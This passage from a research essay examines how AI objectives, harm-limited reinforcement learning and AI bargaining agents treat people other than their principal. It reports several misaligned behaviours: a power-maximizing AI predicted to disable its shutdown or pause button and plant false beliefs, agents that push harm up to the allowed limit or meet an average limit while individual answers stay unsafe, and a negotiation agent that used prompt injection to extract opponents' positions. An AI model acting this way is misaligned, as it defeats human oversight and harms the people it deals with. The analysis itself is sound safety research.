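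The 100-unit example is different because each person holds their own units. The AI can lower one person's amount without changing anyone else's, so all nine floors can bind at the same time. The prediction that others get only the minimum is strongest for things like money and land, which one person can have only if another does not, and weaker for a service that everyone shares.

### Weights in the division of 100 units

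A small weight for the nine can make a difference only if extra units matter less to people who already have many. A common model makes welfare the logarithm of what a person holds, so doubling someone's holdings always adds the same amount of welfare.

Let the principal have a weight of 1 and each of the nine a weight of 0.1. The AI maximizes

log x₀ + 0.1 · (log x₁ + … + log x₉).

At the margin, a unit adds 1/x₀ to the objective if the principal gets it and 0.1/xᵢ if another person does. These are equal at the best plan, so each of the nine others gets a tenth of what the principal gets. Out of 100 units, the principal gets 52.6 and each of the others gets 5.3. Out of 1,000, they get 526 and 53. The nine together get about 47% of the total in both cases.

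| Objective and floor | Each of the nine, total 100 | Principal, total 100 | Each of the nine, total 1,000 | Principal, total 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0, floor of 5 | 5 | 55 | 5 | 955 |
| Weight 0.01, floor of 5 | 5 | 55 | 9.2 | 917 |
| Weight 0.1, floor of 5 | 5.3 | 52.6 | 53 | 526 |
| Max-min | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

When the total is 100, a weight of 0.1 gives each of the nine only slightly more than a floor of 5 does. The difference grows with the total, and once the total passes 545, even a weight of 0.01 gives each of them more than the floor.

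Corollary 2 also shows this. With a weight of 0 and a total of 100, a floor of 5 has the same effect as a weight of 5/55, or about 0.09. With a total of 1,000, it has the same effect as a weight of 5/955, or about 0.005. A fixed floor is therefore like a weight that shrinks as the principal gets richer, and someone would have to keep raising the floor to prevent this.

A max-min floor rises automatically with the total, from 10 units each when the total is 100 to 100 units each when it is 1,000. In this example the floor uses up the whole total, so the principal's objective has no effect. If the rule covered only the nine people other than the principal, they would get 11.1 units each from a total of 100, and the principal would get nothing.

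Where one AI serves everyone, a max-min floor can leave more room for choice, because several impacts may give the worst-off person the same welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues would choose among these by total welfare. But a max-min guarantee can also be very low. If two of the 2,387 annotators had exactly opposite preferences, any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other, so the AI could guarantee everyone no more than the coin-toss level of zero. The other 2,385 could still do better, but only through impacts that left those two at zero.

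### An objective made of everyone's power

An AI could aim to increase what people are able to do instead of their welfare. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective based on the power of every human the AI affects, where power is the ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The AI never tries to find out which goals people have, because goals change and are hard to infer from behaviour.

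The calculation starts with the probability V that a person would reach a given goal if they tried, allowing for their mistakes and for what others are likely to do. A person's power W, in bits, is

W = log₂ Σ V²,

where the sum runs over all the goals they might have. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, and someone who can choose among eight has 3. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes that each have a 50% chance if the person aims for them, gives 4 × ¼ = 1, which is 0 bits.

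The AI tries to minimize the sum of 2^(−ξW) across people, where W is a person's power in bits and ξ measures aversion to inequality. Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1. Someone with 1 bit then adds ½ to the sum, and someone with 10 bits adds 1/1,024. A small increase in power therefore counts 512 times as much for the first person as for the second, so the AI gains little by giving more to people who already have a lot. A separate parameter discourages the AI from trading people's power now against their power later.

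This objective has no principal, since everyone counts in the same way. If power rises in proportion to resources, or more slowly, the AI prefers to split resources equally. In the 100-unit example, each of the ten people would get 10 units, or 100 if the total grew to 1,000. The AI would choose an unequal split only if large holdings brought disproportionately more power.

The formula also protects a person's last choice to some extent. With ξ at 1, no gain in power to one person who starts with 1 bit can justify taking another person from 1 bit to 0. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove more generally that no gain to k such people can make up for the loss as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. They describe this as a rather large aversion to inequality and defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights.

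For a large population, though, the protection is weak. With ξ at 1, the AI would take away one person's last choice if that raised two others from 1 bit to 3 bits each. To rule out every such trade among 8 billion people, ξ would have to be about 33. The objective would then be close to max-min, because it would depend almost entirely on the people with the least power.

Heitzig and Potham also have their AI choose actions at random, with better actions more likely, rather than fully maximize its objective. In their experiment, the AI was 32 times as likely to choose an action as one with twice the expected long-run penalty. They randomize because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and an AI that fully maximized it could push those aspects to extremes, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The drawback is that the AI will sometimes take an action that it expects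 to be worse for people.

In that experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with one human, who was trying to get past a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although nobody had told it where the human wanted to go. Because there was only one human, the experiment could not test how the robot would share power among several.

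Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. The AI would often disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help, and it might disable a pause button if people relied on it heavily. It might give people false beliefs about one another when that helped them coordinate. It could also end up with more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether all such effects are undesirable, since they would occur only when they increased total human power as the formula measures it, but this offers little reassurance if the formula is wrong.

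Heitzig and Potham mention that their measure could also constrain an AI with some other objective. Such an AI might have to keep total human power at or above its starting level. This would bring back the problem of a guaranteed minimum becoming all that people get. Because the limit applies to the total, one person could also lose power as long as others gained enough.

### Who sets the weights

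Even when an objective counts everyone, someone has to decide how much each person counts. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that weights and floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, and they leave open who that should be. They point out that existing methods involve the same choice, but less visibly. In RLHF, a person's influence depends on whether the company recruited them to judge answers and how many they judged.

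A principal who controls the AI would want the others' weights to be low. In the example with 1,000 units, cutting the nine weights from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise the principal's amount from 526 to 690. A regulator could impose either weights or a floor, but weights are harder to check. An inspector can find out whether someone has 5 units, but to find out whether an AI gives that person a weight of 0.1, the inspector would have to examine the AI's objective or infer the weight from many of its decisions.

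Heitzig and Potham's objective avoids this by treating everyone alike, but its designers still have to choose the degree of inequality aversion, the list of possible goals, and who counts as human. Heitzig and Potham expect disputes about the last of these. People can also influence the result in other ways, even with equal weights. Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that when an AI takes its values from society as a whole, people can bias it by manipulating those values.

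### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Adding up welfare requires a common scale. In the Community Alignment calculation, people whose choices follow their preferences more consistently have longer preference vectors, and so have more effect on the total. This gives people a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under RLHF with noisy judgments, a person always does better by reporting stronger preferences than they have. A floor that allows everyone the same absolute loss has a similar weakness, because people who report stronger preferences appear to reach it sooner. Limiting each person's loss to a fraction of their own best outcome avoids this, because doubling the reported strength doubles both the loss and the limit.

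Max-min reverses the incentive, so people get more by understating what a unit is worth to them. Suppose two people divide 100 units, and one reports that a unit is worth 1 while the other reports ½. Maximizing total welfare gives all 100 units to the first person. Max-min gives the first person 33.3 units and the second 66.7, so that both have a reported welfare of 33.3.

The shape of the welfare function matters as much as the scale. If welfare were the square root of a person's holdings instead of the logarithm, a weight of 0.1 would give each of the nine only 0.9 units when the total is 100 and 9.2 when it is 1,000. They would still share in the growth, but when the total is 100, a floor of 5 would protect them better than the weight.

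Heitzig and Potham measure power by probabilities, so the scale runs from 0 to 1 for every goal and every person. They argue that this excludes "utility monsters", people whose enormous gains from resources would justify giving them everything. But the measure also ignores how much people care about their goals and how they feel, so a person in pain with ten options scores higher than a contented person with nine.

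## Agents trained with a limit on harm

The welfare levels in the last section came from solving equations. Most AI systems learn by trial and error and may never find the best plan, so we need experiments to show whether they leave other people at the guaranteed minimum. The closest experiments come from constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can while keeping harm below a limit. The limit works like a welfare floor, because if someone starts with 100 units of welfare and the agent may take away at most 25, their floor is 75.

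In most of these experiments the harm is simulated, as when a robot drives through a danger zone, and nobody's welfare is at stake. The experiments can still show whether agents cause as much harm as the limit allows.

### A price on harm that rises and falls

An agent's policy is its way of choosing actions, and an episode is one run of its task. Let R be the policy's average reward per episode, C its average harm per episode (which researchers call the cost), and d the limit on C. The agent has to find a policy that maximizes R subject to C ≤ d.

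*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues for stating safety requirements as limits on harm instead of subtracting a fixed penalty for harm from the reward. Nobody can tell before training how much harm an agent will do under a given penalty. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to do harm, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The paper also argues that there is generally a point beyond which reducing harm further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. Sufficientarians make a similar claim about raising welfare above the floor.

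The usual training method has the agent maximize

R − λ(C − d),

where the multiplier λ acts as a price on harm. As training goes on, the method adjusts the price by the rule

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where η is a small step size. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this the gradient ascent update. With a limit of 25, a cost of 30 raises the price by 5η and a cost of 20 lowers it by 5η.

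Suppose an agent that does c units of harm earns a reward of 10√c, and training limits harm to 25 units by subtracting a penalty of λ per unit. The agent's best choice is c = 25/λ². At a penalty of 0.5 it does 100 units of harm, so the penalty rises, and at a penalty of 2 it does only 6.25 units, so the penalty falls. The penalty settles at 1, where the agent does 25 units of harm.

The penalty on harm stops changing only when harm equals the limit, or when the penalty has fallen to zero and harm is still below the limit. In the second case, the agent would not do more harm even with no penalty. This is complementary slackness again. Wherever more harm would bring more reward, the method raises a cautious agent's harm to the limit, just as it lowers a reckless agent's.

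The penalty weight, λ, does not always settle during training. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the penalty term is linear in λ, so for a fixed policy the exact best λ is zero when harm is under the limit and the highest allowed value when harm is over it. Changing λ in small steps softens these jumps, but harm can still swing around the limit.

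### How much harm trained agents did

Ray and colleagues tested agents in Safety Gym, a set of simulated rooms where robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe time steps per 1,000-step episode. Across 18 environments, with three training runs in each, agents trained with a multiplier exceeded the limit by 2 to 3% of the amount that an agent trained without one did, and earned about a quarter to a third as much reward. Agents trained with another method, Constrained Policy Optimization, earned 78% as much reward as the agent without a multiplier, but exceeded the limit by 59% as much. These figures count only harm above the limit, so they don't show how far below it agents stayed.

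Spoor and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the limit. They trained agents ten times on each of eight tasks, at two limits per task. On the four navigation tasks, agents with the gradient ascent update averaged 7.8 to 9.6 units of harm when the limit was 10, and 19.9 to 26.7 when it was 25. On four running tasks with a speed limit, they averaged 22 to 28 when the limit was 25, and 315 to 382 when it was 400.

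The extra harm did not always bring extra reward. When the limit for a one-legged hopping robot rose from 25 to 400, its harm rose from 25 to 358 while its reward stayed at about 1,683. The penalty for harm had probably fallen so low that the agent had little reason to avoid even harm that gained it nothing. A loose limit can therefore hurt other people without helping the principal.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *CRAX*, a benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each agent ten times, for 500 million steps. The table compares an agent trained without a limit with one trained with a multiplier and a limit of 25.

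| Task and level | Harm, no limit | Harm, limit of 25 | Reward, no limit | Reward, limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer to goals, 1 | 100.4 | 24.9 | 36.6 | 34.3 |
| Reach with an arm, 2 | 74.1 | 24.9 | 203.6 | 66.6 |
| Push a block, 3 | 461.3 | 24.9 | 49.5 | 5.8 |
| Run under a speed limit, 1 | 1,153.0 | 12.0 | 5,376 | 2,443 |
| Walk past hazards, 1 | 15.0 | 16.6 | 8,262 | 8,974 |
| Walk on two of six legs, 3 | 135.9 | 1.4 | 15.6 | 0.0 |

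In the first three rows, the agent's harm ended almost exactly at the limit. The limit did not constrain the robot walking past hazards, which stayed within 25 even without one. The six-legged robot did little harm because it never learned to walk. The runner used only half of its allowance and probably gave up some reward, since another method earned 2,824 with 29 units of harm.

Agents like the last three were common. The agent with the multiplier ended within 2 units of the limit in only eight of the 24 combinations of task and level. In three others, the agent with no limit also stayed under 25. In many of the rest, the agent with the multiplier seems to have earned less reward than it could have within the limit. At the middle level of steering to goals, for example, it earned 16.7 with 7.3 units of harm, while an agent trained by another method, FOCOPS, earned 73.3 with 24.6.

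The prediction that agents use up the limit is more accurate for the most successful agents. Four of the tasks involve steering a small robot or an arm around obstacles and boundaries. In 11 of their 12 combinations, the highest-earning agent that stayed within the limit did between 23.0 and 24.9 units of harm. On the walking and running tasks, the corresponding agents did between 1.4 and 21.8 units. If a weak agent leaves part of the limit unused, that is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one would. Tomilin and colleagues treat leaving it unused as a fault, and describe some agents as overly conservative because they "underutilize the available safety budget".

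Some agents went far over the limit. One method tracks how much more harm the agent is allowed and imposes a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit. The penalty was too small to have much effect, and the agent did 94 units of harm while steering to goals. Agents that end within the limit may also exceed it earlier in training. Tomilin and colleagues followed four methods through training on the speed-limit task and found that three went over the limit before ending below it.

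*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that see a game world in first person, shows similar results. The harm done by agents with a multiplier followed the limit researchers set, but the agents still crossed it repeatedly because the multiplier kept changing. Yu and colleagues' newer method kept average harm within the limit in all six of its test settings. In several settings on HASARD, it earned more reward than the human baseline while doing less harm.

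### When an average hides the people below it

Developers can train chatbots in the same way. In a method called Safe RLHF, people compare answers separately for helpfulness and for harmfulness. One model learns to score helpfulness and another learns to score harmfulness, where a score of 0 or less counts as safe. The chatbot then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness score at or below 0.

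*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared Safe RLHF with other methods on two small language models, whose average harm scores (which the paper calls "costs") started at 6.2 and 7.5. Safe RLHF lowered them to −12.5 and −6.9, well inside the limit, but made both models less helpful. The paper's own method made both models more helpful, with lower harm scores. Safe RLHF's slack therefore came from imperfect training, not from a lack of helpfulness to gain. A third method left one model over the limit, at 4.1.

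The first model's answers had an average cost of −12.5, yet 9% of them were unsafe. The second model's had an average cost of −6.9, and 23% were unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this problem "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the model meets its limit, though the second answer is unsafe. They also tested further training on a model that already met the average limit, though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training it under the average limit did not make it safer, but training it under a limit on each answer did.

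A welfare floor can fail in the same way. If the nine non-principals in the 100-unit example only had to average 5 units, the AI could give one of them 45 and the other eight nothing, and the principal would give up 45 either way. The principal would even gain from an unequal split if some people took fewer resources to help than others. Suppose the rule averages welfare, and raising welfare by one unit takes 1 unit of resources for a healthy person and 2 for someone who is ill. The AI would then use the fewest resources to reach the average by helping only the healthy.

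The obvious remedy is to set a limit for each person. Peng and colleagues replace every cost below 0 with 0, so that very safe answers cannot make up for unsafe ones, and they let the multiplier rise but never fall. These changes raised the share of safe answers to 96% for one model and 91% for the other. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that reaching 100% is hard because the cost of every possible answer would have to stay within the limit. Even a limit of zero on average harm is hard to meet. *GUARD* (2023) found that agents trained with common methods still did some harm under such a limit.

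Other researchers give each situation its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that use a second neural network to produce these multipliers, but warns that this can worsen the swings in training.

Individual limits determine who is protected, but training can still push harm up to the limit. In Peng and colleagues' method, once an answer is safe, training rewards only its helpfulness, so its harm score can rise to the limit of 0 if that makes it more helpful.

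Where individual limits are impractical, a designer can limit the worst cases. An agent that does no harm in nine episodes out of ten and 250 units in the tenth averages 25. Ray and colleagues mention two kinds of rule that could exclude it. A chance constraint might allow harm to exceed 25 in no more than 5% of episodes. A limit on conditional value at risk caps average harm over the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth of episodes, where this agent averages 250. The chance constraint doesn't limit how bad the worst 5% can be. The limit on conditional value at risk does take the size of those harms into account, although it can still average them across several people.

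### Plans that pass by luck

Measurement errors can also make a floor fail. Suppose an AI considers 100 plans, each of which would give someone a welfare of 9 when the floor is 10. The AI measures each plan's welfare once, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. A plan passes if its error is at least +1, which has a probability of about 16%, so about 16 plans pass although none should.

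The measurements are right on average, but the AI picks only from the plans that passed, and the measurements overstate what every one of those plans gives. The AI also has a reason to prefer them to plans that really give 10, since a plan that gives 9 leaves the principal more. If there were 100 more plans that gave only 8, about two would pass, and the AI would prefer those.

One response is to require a higher reading. If a plan had to measure 12, each plan worth 9 would have a 0.13% chance of passing, and the chance that any of the 100 passed would be about 13%. But an AI that searched 10,000 such plans would find 13 or 14 that passed, on average, so the margin has to grow with the number of plans the AI tries.

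Another response is to measure the plan again after choosing it. One new measurement would catch the problem 84% of the time, and the average of four would catch it about 98% of the time. This works only if a failed plan ends the search or the next plan faces a stricter test. If the AI could retest the 16 plans in turn, with one new measurement each, until one passed, it would find a passing plan about 94% of the time.

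Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use both responses for language models. They set some prompts aside before training. During training, the average cost plus a deliberately large margin must stay within the limit, because training tries out many versions of a model and some will look safe by chance. The finished model then answers the prompts they set aside, and it passes if

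average cost + t · s/√n ≤ limit,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, n is the number of prompts and t depends on the confidence required. With s at 10 and a confidence of 90%, the margin in this final test is about 1.3 for 100 prompts and 0.2 for 4,000. If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of the next candidate.

In 30 trials, every model passed the test and none was unsafe on a large separate set of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues also trained one model by their method and one by Safe RLHF at each of five limits, from 0 down to −12. Their models met all five limits, while the Safe RLHF models failed at −9 and −12. One trial per limit is thin evidence, but it suggests that the margin by which Safe RLHF meets a limit of 0 disappears when the limit gets stricter.

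Testing on new prompts can reveal that a model met the limit by luck, but not that the cost model is biased. If the cost model misses some kind of harm, it will miss it in the new answers too. Peng and colleagues' results may reflect such a bias. For one of their models, Safe RLHF raised the share of answers that the cost model rated safe from 44% to 91%. On other prompts, the share that GPT-4 rated safe rose only from 24% to 51%. GPT-4 may be stricter, but some of the answers newly rated safe by the cost model may also have contained harm that it missed. The guarantee also assumes that users keep asking the same kinds of questions, and it limits only the average harm across answers.

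### Safety margins

In Spoor and colleagues' experiments, harm varied widely between training runs, and some runs exceeded a limit that the average met. The researchers ask whether developers should therefore train with a stricter limit than they need. For example, an agent trained with a limit of 15 could overshoot by several units and still do less than 25 units of harm.

A margin of this kind moves the point where people end up without weakening the pressure towards it. A floor of 10 with a known margin of 2 works the same way as a floor of 12. When Tomilin and colleagues set the limit at 15, 25 and 35, agents with a multiplier adapted to each. Tightening the limit by 10 reduced reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it, so principals have a strong reason to resist margins.

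An AI that is uncertain about outcomes and faces a heavy penalty for a breach will aim above the floor, but how far above depends far more on the uncertainty than on the penalty. Suppose a person's welfare will equal the amount the AI gives them plus a normally distributed error. Each unit given reduces the principal's payoff by 1, and ending below the floor of 10 brings a fixed penalty. The AI raises the amount until one more unit would reduce the expected penalty by only 1.

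| Penalty for a breach | Standard deviation of the error | Amount the AI gives | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 12.7 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 13.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10.3 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10.4 | 0.002% |

Making the penalty ten times as large adds less than 1 unit, and making the AI ten times as precise removes more than 2. The penalty also has to exceed what the AI would lose by complying. If it were only 10, the AI would give the person nothing and accept the penalty.

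Tomilin and colleagues saw a similar effect in the agent that receives a fixed penalty for exceeding its harm limit. With a penalty of 1 or 5, it did about 93 units of harm while steering to goals, far above the limit of 25. With a penalty of 20, it did only 12.2 units, but its reward fell from 34.6 to −11.2, so it was no longer much use for the task.

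## AI agents that bargain for one side

In the training experiments, researchers set the limit on harm and the training method enforced it. In bargaining, each party can enforce a minimum on its own by refusing the deal. A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept, such as the lowest price a seller would take or the highest price a buyer would pay.

Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate with thousands of suppliers, as Liang and Xu (2026) note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. Such an agent serves Walmart, so the supplier is a non-principal, and the floor is the supplier's reservation value, meaning the value of the worst deal it would accept.

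### Why the other party's minimum binds

Suppose a good is worth 100 to a buyer, and the seller would take anything from 40 up. The difference of 60 is the surplus, which the price divides between them. The buyer's AI makes a single offer p, and the seller can only accept or refuse. The AI maximizes

100 − p, subject to p ≥ 40.

Contract theorists call the condition p ≥ 40 the participation constraint, because the seller takes part only if it holds. The constraint binds for the same reason as the floors in the 100-unit example, so the buyer's best offer is 40, which gives the buyer a gain of 60 and the seller no gain.

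This result requires the AI to make all the offers and know the seller's minimum. A delivery platform meets the first requirement if it posts a fare that drivers can only accept or reject.

A reservation value depends on a person's alternatives. If the seller urgently needed cash and would take 25, the offer would fall to 25. Unlike a legal minimum, which is the same for everyone, this floor is lowest for the people with the worst alternatives. Still, a seller who gets exactly their minimum is no worse off than without the deal, and a sufficientarian would object only if that left them without enough.

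The result changes if the seller can make counteroffers. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns proposing a split, and delay makes the surplus worth less to each of them. Let δ be the fraction of its value that a party still gets after waiting one round. The party who proposes first gets a share of

(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂),

where δ₁ is the proposer's patience and δ₂ is the other party's. If both have a δ of 0.9, the proposer gets about 53%. If the other party's δ is only 0.4, the proposer gets about 94%. Being able to answer back therefore protects people well only if they can afford to wait.

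### What private information is worth

Now suppose the seller can again only accept or refuse, but the AI doesn't know whether the seller's minimum is 40 or 60, and each is equally likely. An offer of 60 always succeeds and gains the buyer 40. An offer of 40 would gain the buyer 60 but succeeds only half the time, for an average gain of 30. The AI therefore offers 60, which gives a seller whose minimum is 60 nothing extra. A seller who would have taken 40 gets 20 above their minimum, a gain economists call an information rent.

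Suppose the AI can guess the minimum from the seller's messages. It would switch to an offer of 40 if it became more than two-thirds sure that the seller would accept.

| How often the AI guesses correctly | Buyer's average gain | Average gain of a seller who would take 40 | Deals completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 40 | 20 | 100% |
| 70% | 41 | 6 | 85% |
| 90% | 47 | 2 | 95% |
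| 100% | 50 | 0 | 100% |

An AI that guesses correctly 70% of the time gains only 1 for its principal but takes 14 of the 20 that low-cost sellers would otherwise get. It also wastes some of the surplus because it sometimes offers 40 to a seller who needs 60.

*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested whether an AI can infer a consumer's reservation value, the most they would pay, from conversation. A language model shopped for headphones on behalf of invented consumers, whose reservation values ranged from $50 to $500. In half of the 720 conversations, the model had only a description of the consumer, such as a consultant who travels often. In the other half, it had a dollar budget and an instruction to keep that budget secret. A second model then read each conversation and estimated the consumer's reservation value.

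With descriptions, the estimates rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the consumer's maximum price, compared with only 21 cents with secret budgets. When Alavi and Nozari removed all references to the consumer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations, the figure was still 93 cents. The shopping agent had disobeyed no instruction, but its questions and reactions to prices had revealed how much the consumer would pay. Alavi and Nozari conclude that telling an agent to be discreet cannot solve this, and suggest changes such as an intermediary that hides who is shopping, with some loss of personalization.

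The consumers were fictional, and the researchers decided what each would pay. The experiment therefore shows that one model can recover what another inferred from a description, which may be easier than estimating what a real person would pay. The model that made the estimates never used them to set a price.

An agent can also trick its opponent into revealing a minimum. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and held about 120,000 negotiations over sales, leases and job offers. The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that an opposing AI might obey. The commands made opponents disclose their bargaining positions, and the agent then resisted any offer worse than what they had disclosed.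 It ranked in the bottom 4% of the competition on its opponents' ratings of the experience.

### Models that split evenly or concede

In most experiments, however, language models leave the other side well above its minimum. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had each of five models bargain against a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Each agent knew its own limit, and the researchers varied whether it also knew the other's.

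| Model | Seller's share when both know both limits | Seller's share when only the seller knows both | Buyer's share when only the buyer knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.1% | 28.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6% | 28.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.5% | 32.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.9% | 40.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.6% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

When both agents knew both limits, they split the surplus almost evenly, which is consistent with the theory because neither side could make a final offer. The results in the other two columns count against the theory. An agent that knows the other's limit should be able to take most of the surplus, but in every model the better-informed agent got less than half. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious price and the informed agent conceded towards it.

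Liang and Xu similarly found that all nine models split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts, in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, the seller did not, and both knew how costly delay was to each of them. When delay was much more costly to the buyer, the buyer's predicted share of the surplus was about 13%, but buyers played by the models got 40%. When delay was much more costly to the seller, the buyer's predicted share was 91%, but buyers played by the models got 71%.

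Results varied widely between developers. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. With Alibaba's most capable model, Qwen3-Max, buyers got 91%, which left sellers close to their minimum. Liang and Xu attribute this to soft selling, because Qwen3-Max also sold badly against other companies' models. A party can end up near its floor because its own agent is weak, even if the opposing agent isn't especially good at finding the floor.

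### What stronger agents took

The surplus was less evenly divided when one agent was stronger. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) paired five models from 2025 in every combination for 15,000 negotiations over products from Craigslist and Amazon. Neither agent knew the other's limit. The agents' instructions included expert tactics, such as opening with an aggressive offer and conceding slowly.

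OpenAI's o3 did best, averaging 77% of the surplus as a seller and 47% as a buyer. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price quickly enough to close nearly 96% of the deals that could benefit both sides. Its opponents' shares depended on how well they resisted. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 11.6% of the surplus when it bought from o3, while o3 kept 32.3% when it bought from another copy of itself.

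Even in the most lopsided pairing, the weaker side did better than its minimum on average. But Bergemann and colleagues also included products for which no price suited both sides, so any deal would push at least one side below its minimum. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, while o3 never did as the seller.

In Liang and Xu's experiment, 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations with itself ended in a contract that lost money for one side, despite an instruction to refuse such contracts. The most capable model from each company never accepted such a contract when negotiating with a copy of itself. A reservation value protects people only if whoever bargains for them can calculate it and refuses anything worse.

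Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate the prices of real electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent had a budget and was told to get the lowest possible price, while the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and was told to maximize profit. Stronger models got better prices in both roles, but the seller's model had more effect on the price. Changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

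In *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Each employee told Claude what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price, and could not intervene afterward. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, some employees were represented by the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 and others by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

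For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The employees did not seem to notice the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Anthropic did not report how close the prices came to anyone's reservation value, so the experiment shows that a better agent gets its side a better price, but not how far it could push the price.

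An agent's bargaining advantage depends on how strong the other side's agent is. In Liang and Xu's experiment, buyers using GPT-5-mini got 35% of the surplus against sellers using the stronger GPT-5.2. When the models swapped roles, buyers got 52%. If both sides have equally good agents, neither has an obvious way to push the other down to its minimum. The prediction is therefore more relevant when a company has a strong agent and its customers or suppliers have a weak one or none.

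### Instructions and training to win

Telling an agent to bargain hard has had mixed effects. In their competition, Vaccaro and colleagues scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, dominant agents claimed more and warm agents claimed less. But warm agents reached more deals, so they gained more overall in negotiations over several issues. A principal gains from offering better terms if harshness drives the other side away.

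In Project Deal, some employees told their agents to negotiate hard and others asked them to be friendly. One wanted colleagues to see him as nice and hoped to help others explore their hobbies, so his objective already included the other party's interests. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices those employees had set. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers' agents with large budgets settled early and got smaller discounts, even though all the agents were told to seek the lowest price. The agents with large budgets seem to have treated a price well within budget as good enough.

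A more specific instruction, the stated cost of delay, had a larger effect. In Liang and Xu's experiment, it accounted for 90% of the variation in buyers' shares that their design could explain. A company can choose how patient its agent acts, whatever delay actually costs the company. However, both agents in the experiment knew each other's stated patience, and a real opponent might not believe such a claim.

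Training on profit changed behaviour more than general instructions did. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward equal to its share of the surplus. Trained as a buyer that knew both sides' limits, it moved the price in its own favour by about 45% of the surplus. Trained as a seller, it moved the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the second method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money and fell below the floor.

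When the researchers instead trained one model to play both roles against itself, prices shifted in the seller's favour and more deals failed. Bergemann and colleagues found that teaching small models to imitate a stronger negotiator roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Further training by trial and error restored the number of deals but lost some of the extra surplus. They blame a reward that did not distinguish between walking away from a bad deal and accepting one.

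So the even bargains reached by models that were not trained for these negotiations are weak evidence about agents that a company has optimized for profit. Those models had learned to be helpful and agreeable in conversation. The profit-trained models were small, though, and no experiment here trained a leading model for profit.

### Developers' rules about the other party

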